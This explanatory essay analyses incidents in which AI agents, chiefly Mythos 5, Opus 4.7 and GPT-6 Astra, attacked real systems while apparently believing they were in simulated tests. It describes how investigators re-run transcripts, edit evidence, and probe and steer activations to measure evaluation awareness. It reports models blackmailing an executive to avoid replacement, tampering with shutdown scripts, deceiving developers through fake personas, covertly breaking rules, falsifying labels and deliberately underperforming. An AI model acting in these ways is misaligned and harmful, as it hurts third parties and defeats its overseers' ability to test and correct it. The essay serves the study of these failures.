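Every percentage in the middle two columns corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 48, so there were probably 48 runs of each version. The registration record lowered the rate of action by 2 points, and the banner lowered it by 46. Assuming 48 runs of each, the 95% interval for the record's effect runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 17, and the interval for the banner's effect runs from a fall of 28 points to a fall of 64. The uncertainty would be larger if the runs came from several points in the transcript, but the banner's effect is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

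So Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission affected what it did. Most of the runs that still touched the company's system after the banner only read from it, such as by browsing public pages. But the model made almost no effort to check whether it was authorised. It had never asked anyone, and in Anthropic's re-runs its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

### Changing the instructions to test a motive

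Researchers have used the same method when a model's goal was in dispute. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had tampered with a script that was about to shut down their computer before they had finished solving maths problems. The models appeared to be protecting themselves.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation in "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?" (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. The instructions had not made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped tampering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

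A model that wanted to keep running would have had just as much reason to tamper under the new instructions, so the result favours the simpler explanation. The result does not cover every model, since Palisade reported in a later paper that several, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered when explicitly instructed not to.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the general case for this kind of follow-up, which it calls model forensics. It argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason for it.

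Anthropic made a similar change to the instructions of its internal research model, telling it that it could end the run with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. According to Anthropic, the model then gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. From the later point where it was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs.

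The attack therefore depended heavily on the model having no acceptable way to quit. The simulation belief may still have been necessary, because the model needed some justification for breaking into the neighbouring machines. But the belief alone does not fully explain the attack, since removing the pressure to continue was enough to end many runs before the model attacked anyone.

### Testing a single sentence

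Investigators can also change the model's reasoning without changing the evidence. At action 82, Mythos 5 wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Deleting that sentence is not enough to test whether it mattered, because the model may soon make the same claim in different words.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues remove an idea from the model's reasoning, resample until it no longer reappears, and then compare what the model does. One of their cases was an experiment in which models facing replacement blackmailed an employee. The models often wrote about their own survival before doing so, but removing those sentences had little effect on how often they went on to blackmail, so the stated reason apparently did little to cause it.

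They also found that sentences written by the researchers had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model wrote itself. An investigator studying action 82 could therefore let Mythos 5 rewrite the passage many times, keep the versions in which it concluded that the internet was real, and continue the run from each of those. These runs would be identical up to the rewritten passage, unlike runs sorted by what the agent happened to write, so any later difference must come from the passage or from chance.

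However, the passage may contain more than the belief. A model that concludes "this is real" will often add "so I should stop," and the second clause could account for the passage's whole effect. The same doubt applies to the 100% stopping rate after Anthropic inserted a sentence about the research model's situation, because we would need the sentence's exact wording to know whether it hinted at what the model should do.

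### Can an edited transcript stand in for the real run?

Edited transcripts can look artificial. A model that notices a strange line in a tool output may take it as another sign that the environment is staged. Evidence meant to show that the target was real could then have the opposite effect. Anthropic acknowledges that its insertions and simulated replies cannot perfectly reproduce the original environments.

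We can partly check for this by reading what the model writes after the edit. At action 67, the evidence of a real system made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target might be real, so it did not simply dismiss the edit as a trick. Another useful control would be to add irrelevant text of the same length, like the neutral sentence used with the research model. Neither check rules out subtler effects, so a result deserves more confidence if it holds across several differently worded edits.

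A second objection is that one incident provides only one starting point. Running a model 1,000 times from action 67 gives a precise estimate of what it does there, after that particular history, but little evidence of what it does elsewhere. Anthropic similarly notes that, in its interviews, more samples from the same actions would add little precision because those samples are so closely correlated.

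Rates can differ even between experiments that start from the same point, action 67. When Anthropic sampled a single turn from there, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of runs, compared with the 45% that acted outside the test environment in the experiment with edited evidence. The experiments differed in length and in what counted as going ahead, which is another reason to trust comparisons within one experiment more than single rates.

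Investigators can reduce the problem by choosing several decision points before they see any results and by using every affected run. They could do this with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The models' developer also built new simulated exercises and ran Mythos 5 from the beginning of each. This removes the dependence on one history but brings back the difficulty that the model is right when it says that everything is fake.

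Giving other models the same transcript can show how much the history alone explains. At action 67, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead in every run, so the transcript evidently did not force the next step. But when Anthropic repeated the test with the internal research model's transcript, cut off just before that model began attacking the neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never declined. The influence of the history evidently varies between transcripts.

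### When the choice has already been made

The most serious objection is that the evidence may be changed too late. If an agent makes its choice early and sticks to it, changing the evidence afterward will have little effect, even if the choice depended entirely on a belief. An investigator who tested only late points would wrongly conclude that the belief had never mattered.

In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder about scope worked less often the more turns Mythos 5 had taken since receiving it. The reminder was an inserted user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing Mythos 5 read before its next action, it stopped in 90% of runs. With one of its own turns in between, it stopped in 55%, with two in 45% and with three in 40%. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model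 continues with something mainly because it is already doing it, and reports the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

In the later versions, the researchers filled the turns between the reminder and the next action with turns from the original run, which had no such reminder. The edited transcript therefore shows an agent that received an order and ignored it up to three times. In practice the model would rarely do this, since it obeyed a fresh reminder nine times out of ten. The rates may have fallen partly because a model that appears to have disobeyed an instruction is more likely to disobey it again.

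In October 2026, Anthropic applied the method to another incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project during AISI's tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results. This time the researchers compared edits made before the attack with edits made during it.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when the model's own notes were edited before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, the share of runs in which it started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of runs, and in 5% when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. With 100 runs of each version, that difference could easily be chance.

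Anthropic again attributes the difference to momentum. After several steps, the model concluded from its progress notes that somebody had already validated its approach. It reasoned that the project's maintainers were part of the simulation but described other people in the same conversation as real, a distinction that is hard to justify from the evidence.

The fall from 83% to 13% is the largest effect of a pre-attack warning in these experiments, but the belief that the targets were real may not explain all of it. The warning also mentioned harm, which the model might not otherwise have considered. And because the warning appeared in the model's own notes, the model may have treated it as a conclusion it had already reached. To separate these effects, the researchers would need one version of the warning that stated the developers were real without mentioning harm, and another that mentioned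 harm without stating whether the developers were real.

The investigation that AISI published on the same day seems to conflict with this result. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that attacks did not become less frequent when AISI's researchers stated clearly that the target was a real person with no part in the test. AISI used simulated copies of its test, and the two edits differed in wording and in where the model read them. Either the wording or the placement could explain the conflict. The model may give more weight to a warning of harm than to a fact from which it has to infer the harm, or more weight to its own notes than to other text.

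Here too, the history did not make the attack inevitable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point, while three other models started it in between 0% and 13% of runs from the same point.

Early commitment is less of a problem for the PyPI run, because Anthropic tested it at action 58, before the model had formed its plan, and at action 67, before the model had fully committed. But by action 58 the model had already spent about 30 actions on the internet while treating it as simulated. A re-run from action 30, with the prompt's statement about the internet removed, would come closer to testing what the belief contributed to the plan.

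### Who can run these tests

Re-running the incident requires access to the model involved. Anyone can give the published PyPI transcript to another model, but Mythos 5 remains restricted to selected cybersecurity partners, as Kumari notes, so most outside researchers cannot check whether Mythos 5 behaves differently when they edit a line.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to find out how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to find out what in the agent's training led to the behaviour,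 and whether the developer's planned remedy addresses that cause.

To re-run an incident this way, METR says, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They need complete transcripts or the test environments. A transcript is enough for sampling the agent's next step, but in a longer run the investigator also has to supply replies from every server the agent contacts. A copy of the original environment does this better than another model simulating them. METR also asks for interviews with staff and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

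METR's work on the Hugging Face attack fell well short of that. Its team had only six days on OpenAI's premises and worked mainly from records of what the agents had already done. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth on OpenAI's models. One of the models involved in the attack was an unreleased internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and outsiders cannot re-run it without OpenAI's permission.

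A re-run could test the most important belief in that case, the agents' mistaken idea that a scorer would read their transcripts. The investigator would take an agent that already had its flag, tell it that OpenAI would check only the flag, and see whether it submitted the flag or still attacked Hugging Face. This would be fairly simple with one agent but not with the whole attack, because hundreds of agents were answering one another's messages, and changing one agent's behaviour would soon make the others' recorded replies out of date.

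Outside investigators also depend on the company's goodwill. METR says that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR has since agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents as well. By the time Anthropic published its assessment on 9 September, the two had signed an eight-week agreement that they can extend. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In describing the agreement, Anthropic does not say whether METR may re-run the models. Re-running would be particularly useful for the early version of Opus 4.6, since Anthropic has not re-run that incident itself.

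METR does not appear to have published its findings on the hacking incidents by 5 November, so the evidence from the re-runs of the PyPI transcript still comes from Anthropic's account of its own model. METR did publish a report that day about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from METR's work on the incidents.

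## Experiments on how belief in a test changes behaviour

A re-run starts from one agent's history, which may already have determined what the agent does next. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a situation and running fresh copies of a model through it hundreds of times. They can change any detail without harming real people. But every such run is a test, so the model is right whenever it says it is being tested.

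Believing that it is being tested could make a model behave better or worse, but the excuse "I thought it was a test" only makes sense if the belief makes it behave worse. A model has more reason to follow the rules if it expects someone to grade its actions, and less if it thinks nobody can be hurt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mentions both possibilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that good behaviour in the company's own tests may not show that a model is well aligned, and that careless behaviour may come from a mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment.

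### Blackmail, sorted by what the model said

The best-known figures come from "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), a set of experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that Anthropic published. In one scenario, the model handles email for an invented company. It learns from some messages that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it, and from others that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

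In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

The model behaved far better when it said it was in a test, which seems to contradict the excuse that it misbehaved because it thought it was being tested. But the researchers controlled neither the statement nor the blackmail. The model produced both in the same run, so something earlier in that run could have caused both.

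Suppose, for example, that the model happens to think carefully in 100 of 200 runs and rushes in the other 100. Careful thought helps it notice how conveniently the emails fit together, so it says "test" in 90 of the careful runs and only 10 of the hasty ones. Careful thought also helps it see that blackmail is wrong, so it blackmails in 10% of the careful runs and 60% of the hasty ones, whatever it has said about a test:

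| Invented example | Said "test" | Said "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runs | 9 of 90 blackmailed | 1 of 10 blackmailed |
| Hasty runs | 6 of 10 blackmailed | 54 of 90 blackmailed |
| All runs | 15 of 100 (15%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The bottom row looks much like the real result, although in this example the statement had no effect on the blackmail at all.

The behaviour could also influence the stated belief. A model already drafting a threat might describe the executive as real, because a threat works only on a real person.

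Telling a model to think about whether it is being tested also gives it a clue that it is. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which examined whether agents would cover up crimes, tried adding a similar sentence to its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 then always said that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 said so seven times out of ten. The transcripts contained evidence that the models took the added sentence as a sign of a test. Their answers therefore do not show what they believed when nobody asked, and the same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4. The paper also cites the blackmail experiment as showing that models choose to behave well only in evaluations, but sorting runs by the model's stated belief cannot establish that.

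*SayDo* (2026) avoids this clue by counting the suspicions that models voiced in their reasoning. The models controlled simulated robots and received some hazardous tasks. For each of the three models with openly available weights, runs were unsafe less often when the model suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of those runs were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. The blackmail experiment showed the same pattern, but here the tasks themselves could explain it, since a crudely staged hazard is easier both to recognise as a test and to refuse.

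Even if the suspicion caused the whole 15-point difference, it might not distort the results of such tests by much:

understatement of the unsafe rate = share of runs with suspicion × difference in unsafe rates

If a model suspected a test in half of its runs, the test would understate its unsafe rate by 7.5 points. Across the models in *SayDo*, the share of runs with such suspicion was 19% when the model answered a single prompt and 6% when it kept controlling the robot. At 6%, the test would understate the unsafe rate by less than one point. The true share could be larger, because a model may suspect a test without writing so.

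### Changing what the reasoning says about the test

In a stronger experiment, researchers control whether the model thinks it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did this in "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert actions. A model acts covertly when it hides something relevant from the people it works for, for instance by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly. After training, the share of test runs in which o3 acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%.

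The trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, so they might have been behaving well because they thought they were being tested. The researchers altered the parts of the models' reasoning about being tested and measured how often the models then acted covertly. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), reasoning that explicitly recognises a test can reduce covert actions, and removing it can increase them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

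This is better evidence than the blackmail rates, because differences in how carefully the model happened to think can't explain the effect of an edit the researchers made. But a sentence such as "they are checking whether I hide things" also reminds the model that hiding things is wrong. A fair comparison would need a sentence with the same reminder and no mention of a test. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by researchers can have weaker effects than a model's own, so the edits may also understate how much the thought matters when it arises naturally.

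A model that recognises an anti-scheming test can easily guess that the testers want honesty. In other tests, it may guess that they want something else. One model in *SayDo* treated its belief that it was being tested as a reason to go ahead with a hazardous pour. It noted that its environment was a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then wrote that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

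In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model can easily reason the same way and suppose that the judge will reward a successful attack, since the organisers plainly want the flag. OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and many responded by working out how to make a stolen answer look honestly earned. The restraint that Apollo and OpenAI found may therefore not carry over to hacking exercises.

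After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of this temptation. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in a service that was not an authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. Both models often wrote about the test's design, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's remarks were about the planted service itself. Such suspicions evidently didn't reliably stop it from attacking, but without a breakdown by run we can't say whether it attacked in the same runs in which it voiced them.

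### How well models recognise a test

In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The usual score for this task, AUROC, is the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

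Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own models. We can't treat the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 as one or two years of progress, because the transcripts and questions also changed.

The models also often mistook real sessions for tests. In one part of the study, six models answered two questions about each of a set of real coding sessions. On average, they answered "test" 41% of the time when the agent in the session was Claude Opus 4.5, 53% when it was a GPT model and 60% when it was a Gemini model. The agents' writing style explains more of this difference than the users' tasks do. So a model that calls a situation a test may partly be reacting to how an AI agent writes, which is not evidence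 about whether anyone would be hurt.

The answers also depended on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two sets of work-like test tasks, it almost never answered "evaluation", but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it gave that answer about nine times out of ten. Both answers can be sensible, because a test can consist of real work, such as fixing a bug in real software. But whether an investigator who asked only one of the questions reported that the model recognised the tests would depend on which one they asked.

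All these scores measure what a model can do when asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to tell a test from real use and the tendency to think about the difference as separate things to measure. The tendency varies widely with context. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In records of OpenAI's employees using coding agents for ordinary work, the agents' reasoning showed such awareness only 0.76% of the time.

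Rates as high as Apollo's can make a test hard to use. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model for the same reason. The paper also finds that models' internal activity reflects the distinction between tests and real use.

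One remedy is to take the record of a real task, cut it off partway and let the new model continue from there. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed much less awareness of being tested in such continuations than in traditional tests, both when answering questions and when working as an agent. Three measures were all within 2.6 times their level in real use.

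OpenAI used the method to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, but it also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks on which neither model had expressed this awareness in writing. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so stated suspicion does not explain the difference. Unstated suspicion might, but it would have to be common enough to account for a gap equal to more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's flags.

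None of these measurements covers the mistake that agents made in 2026. Researchers label each transcript either "test" or "real use", but the incidents were both. A model that read the first thousand actions of the PyPI run and answered "test" would be marked correct, because the run was a test. A model could therefore classify transcripts very accurately while failing to identify that the package registry belonged to somebody.

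### Attacks on a simulated internet

After the August incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, AISI built a simulation to see whether other models would do the same. The tested model received a difficult security task and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model could not reach any real systems, because other language models simulated the reply to every command.

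AISI published "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real targets will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Astra invented people to deceive the project's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

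We know little about whether Astra believed these developers were real people. OpenAI says the model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. It was unclear how much this affected its actions, and AISI was running further experiments to find out. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results.

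Astra's attack rate on the real internet could therefore differ widely from 29.2%. It could be close to zero if every attack depended on recognising the simulation, about the same if none did, or higher if some runs held back because the model expected testers to be watching. The lowest figures are harder to count on after Mythos 5, which had called real systems simulated before attacking them. The Indian Express reports that in AISI's later experiments, stating that the target was a real human did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate.

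The comparison between models has the same weakness. Astra may be more willing to attack strangers than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it may be better at recognising that the strangers are not real. In Apollo's separate tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated more often than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting (41.1% against 27.7%). That makes the second explanation worth taking seriously, but a difference of that size would be unlikely to raise the attack rate from zero to 29.2% unless the belief almost entirely determined whether a model attacked.

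In OpenAI's planted-flag test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the other way round. Astra may have shown both effects, keeping away from the flag because it suspected a trap and attacking the developers because it suspected they were fake. The evidence for this is thin, since Astra's reasoning about the planted-flag test was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. The tests also gave the models different opportunities. The planted-flag test offered an unauthorised service close to the task, while the other test offered a whole internet with people to persuade.

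The most informative result came when AISI changed the rules. In runs that OpenAI describes, Astra carried out the unsanctioned behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first rate, 12%, is well below the 29.2% in the other account. The two accounts may cover different runs or count differently, so it is safer to compare figures only within one account.

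The developers were fake under both sets of instructions, but the clearer rule removed almost all of the attacks. If noticing the simulation had been enough to make Astra ignore its limits, the clearer rule would have made little difference. Believing it was in a simulation may therefore have helped Astra go ahead with an attack when the rules were unclear, but it rarely led the model to break a clear rule. However, Astra may have inferred from the clearer rule what the testers would check, and obeyed because it expected to be graded on that.

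Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that when Astra attacked despite being told it had no internet connection, it argued that the attack was not dangerous or that it was not forbidden. Only the first argument depends on the targets being fake. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of the runs that OpenAI describes, which fits a concern with whether the attack was forbidden. In 27%, it proceeded after receiving only automated messages. According to Help Net Security, the automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even after noting that a person probably hadn't written it.

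### Varying the judge and the victim separately

Most of these experiments compare "test" with "real", which changes two things together. In a typical test, somebody will judge the run and the targets are fake. In ordinary use, nobody is marking the model and the people it deals with exist. If a judge restrains the model and fake targets release it, the two effects can cancel out. Here are invented attack rates for all four combinations:

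| What the model believes | Nobody will judge the run | Somebody will judge the run |
|---|---|---|
| The targets are real | 30% | 10% |
| The targets are fake | 50% | 30% |

An experimenter who compared ordinary use (top left) with a typical test (bottom right) would find 30% in both and conclude that the model's beliefs about being tested made no difference. In fact, believing in a judge lowers the attack rate by 20 points in either row, and believing that the targets are fake raises it by 20 points in either column:

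test − ordinary use = effect of the judge + effect of fake targets = −20 + 20 = 0

The blackmail result combines effects in this way. If saying "test" did affect Claude Opus 4, the model may have held back because it expected to be judged, even though it also thought there was no executive to hurt. Believing the scenario was simulated could then still have made the model more dangerous, provided that expecting to be judged had a larger effect.

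The other two combinations also occur outside experiments. The AISI exercise with live internet access had both a judge and real targets, while an agent working on a database of made-up customers has neither.

An experimenter could create all four combinations by telling the model, in separate sentences, whether anyone will score or read the run and whether the systems it meets are live or copies. The wording of the scope rule should stay the same, since AISI's rewritten rule had a large effect. Afterwards, the experimenter should ask some copies of the model whether they believed anyone would score or read the run, and other copies whether they believed the systems were live. If the answers always changed together, the experiment would not have separated the two beliefs, however different the instructions were. This could easily happen, because a model that learns its customers are invented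 has good reason to suspect a test.

Present measures of evaluation awareness often mix the two. One of Li and colleagues' 20 questions asks whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world, and "no" counts as a vote for "test". The agent with the made-up customers would be right to answer "no", but that answer would count as recognising an evaluation when none was taking place. Continuing a real task, as OpenAI does, makes the judge harder to notice, but the world is still simulated, and a model can find mistakes in it. When OpenAI had another model pick the real record from a pair, that model chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

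One of Apollo's tests of Astra comes closer to changing only the victim. The model had to label data for a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, and it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra may still have inferred from the explanation what the testers cared about. Testing a third prompt, which said that somebody would check the labels but didn't mention harm, would show how much of the improvement could come from expecting a check alone.

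## Looking for the belief in the model's internal activity

A model told that its targets are real may not believe it, and what it writes next is only another stated belief. Models can also notice more than they write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When the testers asked after each task, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have suggested that the newer model recognised tests less often.

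Researchers therefore also look for the belief in the calculations that produce the text.

### Reading activations with a probe

A language model turns each token of its text into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Dozens of layers add to these numbers in turn, and the model uses the final list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. A concept such as "this server is real" often corresponds to a direction rather than a single number. A direction is a fixed pattern in which some activations rise together while others fall.

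A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a pattern. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the total through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

probability of "test" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b))

Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and the probe had weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function would turn into a probability of about 0.82.

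To find the probe's weights, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the weights until the probe gives high values to tests and low values to ordinary use. A cruder method, which needs no adjusting, is to average the activations over each group of texts and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Researchers then score a new text by how far its activations point in that direction.

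A probe is best tested on texts unlike those it was trained on. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used the cruder method on all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained their most reliable probe on questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each paired once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". On a separate set of prompts, the probe distinguished testing from deployment with an AUROC of 0.816, where guessing scores 0.5. Sorting the prompts by length scored 0.584, and a random direction scored 0.517. The probe evidently detected more than length, but the researchers chose its layer by its score on those same prompts, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high.

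The researchers also applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception. It classified between 37% and 100% of each set as test-like, which they take as a sign that models may recognise such tests. But it also classified some real users' requests as tests because they looked like benchmark maths problems.

### Test-like wording or a belief?

A probe that reacts to the look of a maths problem may be detecting how tests are written rather than a belief about being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) checked this on Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe trained in the usual way to distinguish benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chats. When another model rewrote real users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed all the test prompts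 that were written as casual conversation. Rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to layout rather than style.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had raised a similar objection to probes for truth in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023). Probes trained on plain true and false statements did badly on statements containing "not".

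Better training data may remove the shortcut. A probe that Devbunova trained on all four combinations of layout and purpose misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and none of the conversational test prompts. The perfect score on the test prompts is a little suspicious, though, because they were just the first lines of dialogues from a test collection, and a first line contains little to show that anybody is being tested. The probe may partly have learned what lines from that collection look like.

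The agents in the 2026 incidents really were being tested, so even a perfect probe for tests would not show whether they believed their targets were simulated. To detect that belief, researchers would need training examples in which the agent is always being tested but its target is sometimes real and sometimes simulated. They would also have to vary the wording so that the probe could not just learn to recognise the word "simulated".

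### Steering

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition calls for an intervention, and steering is one. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is reading or writing:

new activation = old activation + α × c

Here c is the direction, scaled to the usual size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If c points towards "test", a positive α should make the model act more as though it were being tested, and a negative α should make it do so less.

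Tim Tian Hua and colleagues tried this in "Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed" (2025). They first trained a model to write type hints, optional notes in Python code about the kind of data it handles, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering the model towards "deployment" then reduced this behaviour. Because the researchers had trained the behaviour themselves, they knew when to expect it and could tell that steering had worked. A behaviour that arises without such training may not depend on the same direction.

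Nguyen and colleagues had much less success steering a model that was deliberately underperforming. Llama answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when its prompt led it to underperform. Steering with the researchers' test-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama did not use the representation the probes detect when it underperformed.

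Nguyen and colleagues also steered the model with labelled directions that another network had identified. The best direction recovered about 25%, but the researchers could not tell whether it had changed the model's beliefs or only added noise. A direction labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so noise is hard to rule out.

Steering can also damage the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used Hua and colleagues' direction, built from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. Steering towards "evaluator" made three openly available models more likely to write about being evaluated, but a fourth, Qwen3-32B, returned nothing at some settings. An agent that returns nothing can't attack anyone, so before attributing a fall in attacks to a change of belief, researchers would have to check that the agent can still do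 harmless work and that a random direction of the same strength doesn't have the same effect.

Those checks would not detect a direction that represents two beliefs at once. The phrase "AI evaluator" suggests both that someone is judging the model and that the setting is artificial, and these beliefs can affect behaviour in opposite ways. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found that steering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, but that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Researchers could try to separate the two beliefs by building one direction from pairs that differ only in whether somebody will judge the run and another from pairs that differ only in whether the target is real.

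Further training can also make a direction outdated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared successive training stages of two Olmo models. The first stage after the base model rotated the evaluation direction by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one, while later stages moved it by less than 4 degrees. Unrelated directions would usually be close to 90 degrees apart, so much of the original direction survived, but a probe fitted to the base model could still give wrong readings on later versions. Researchers with access to the model can refit the probe, and an investigation of Mythos 5 should use activations from Mythos 5 itself.

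According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic's own testing includes a search of the model's activations for unstated awareness of being tested. The company then uses steering to suppress that awareness and studies whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Translating activations into words

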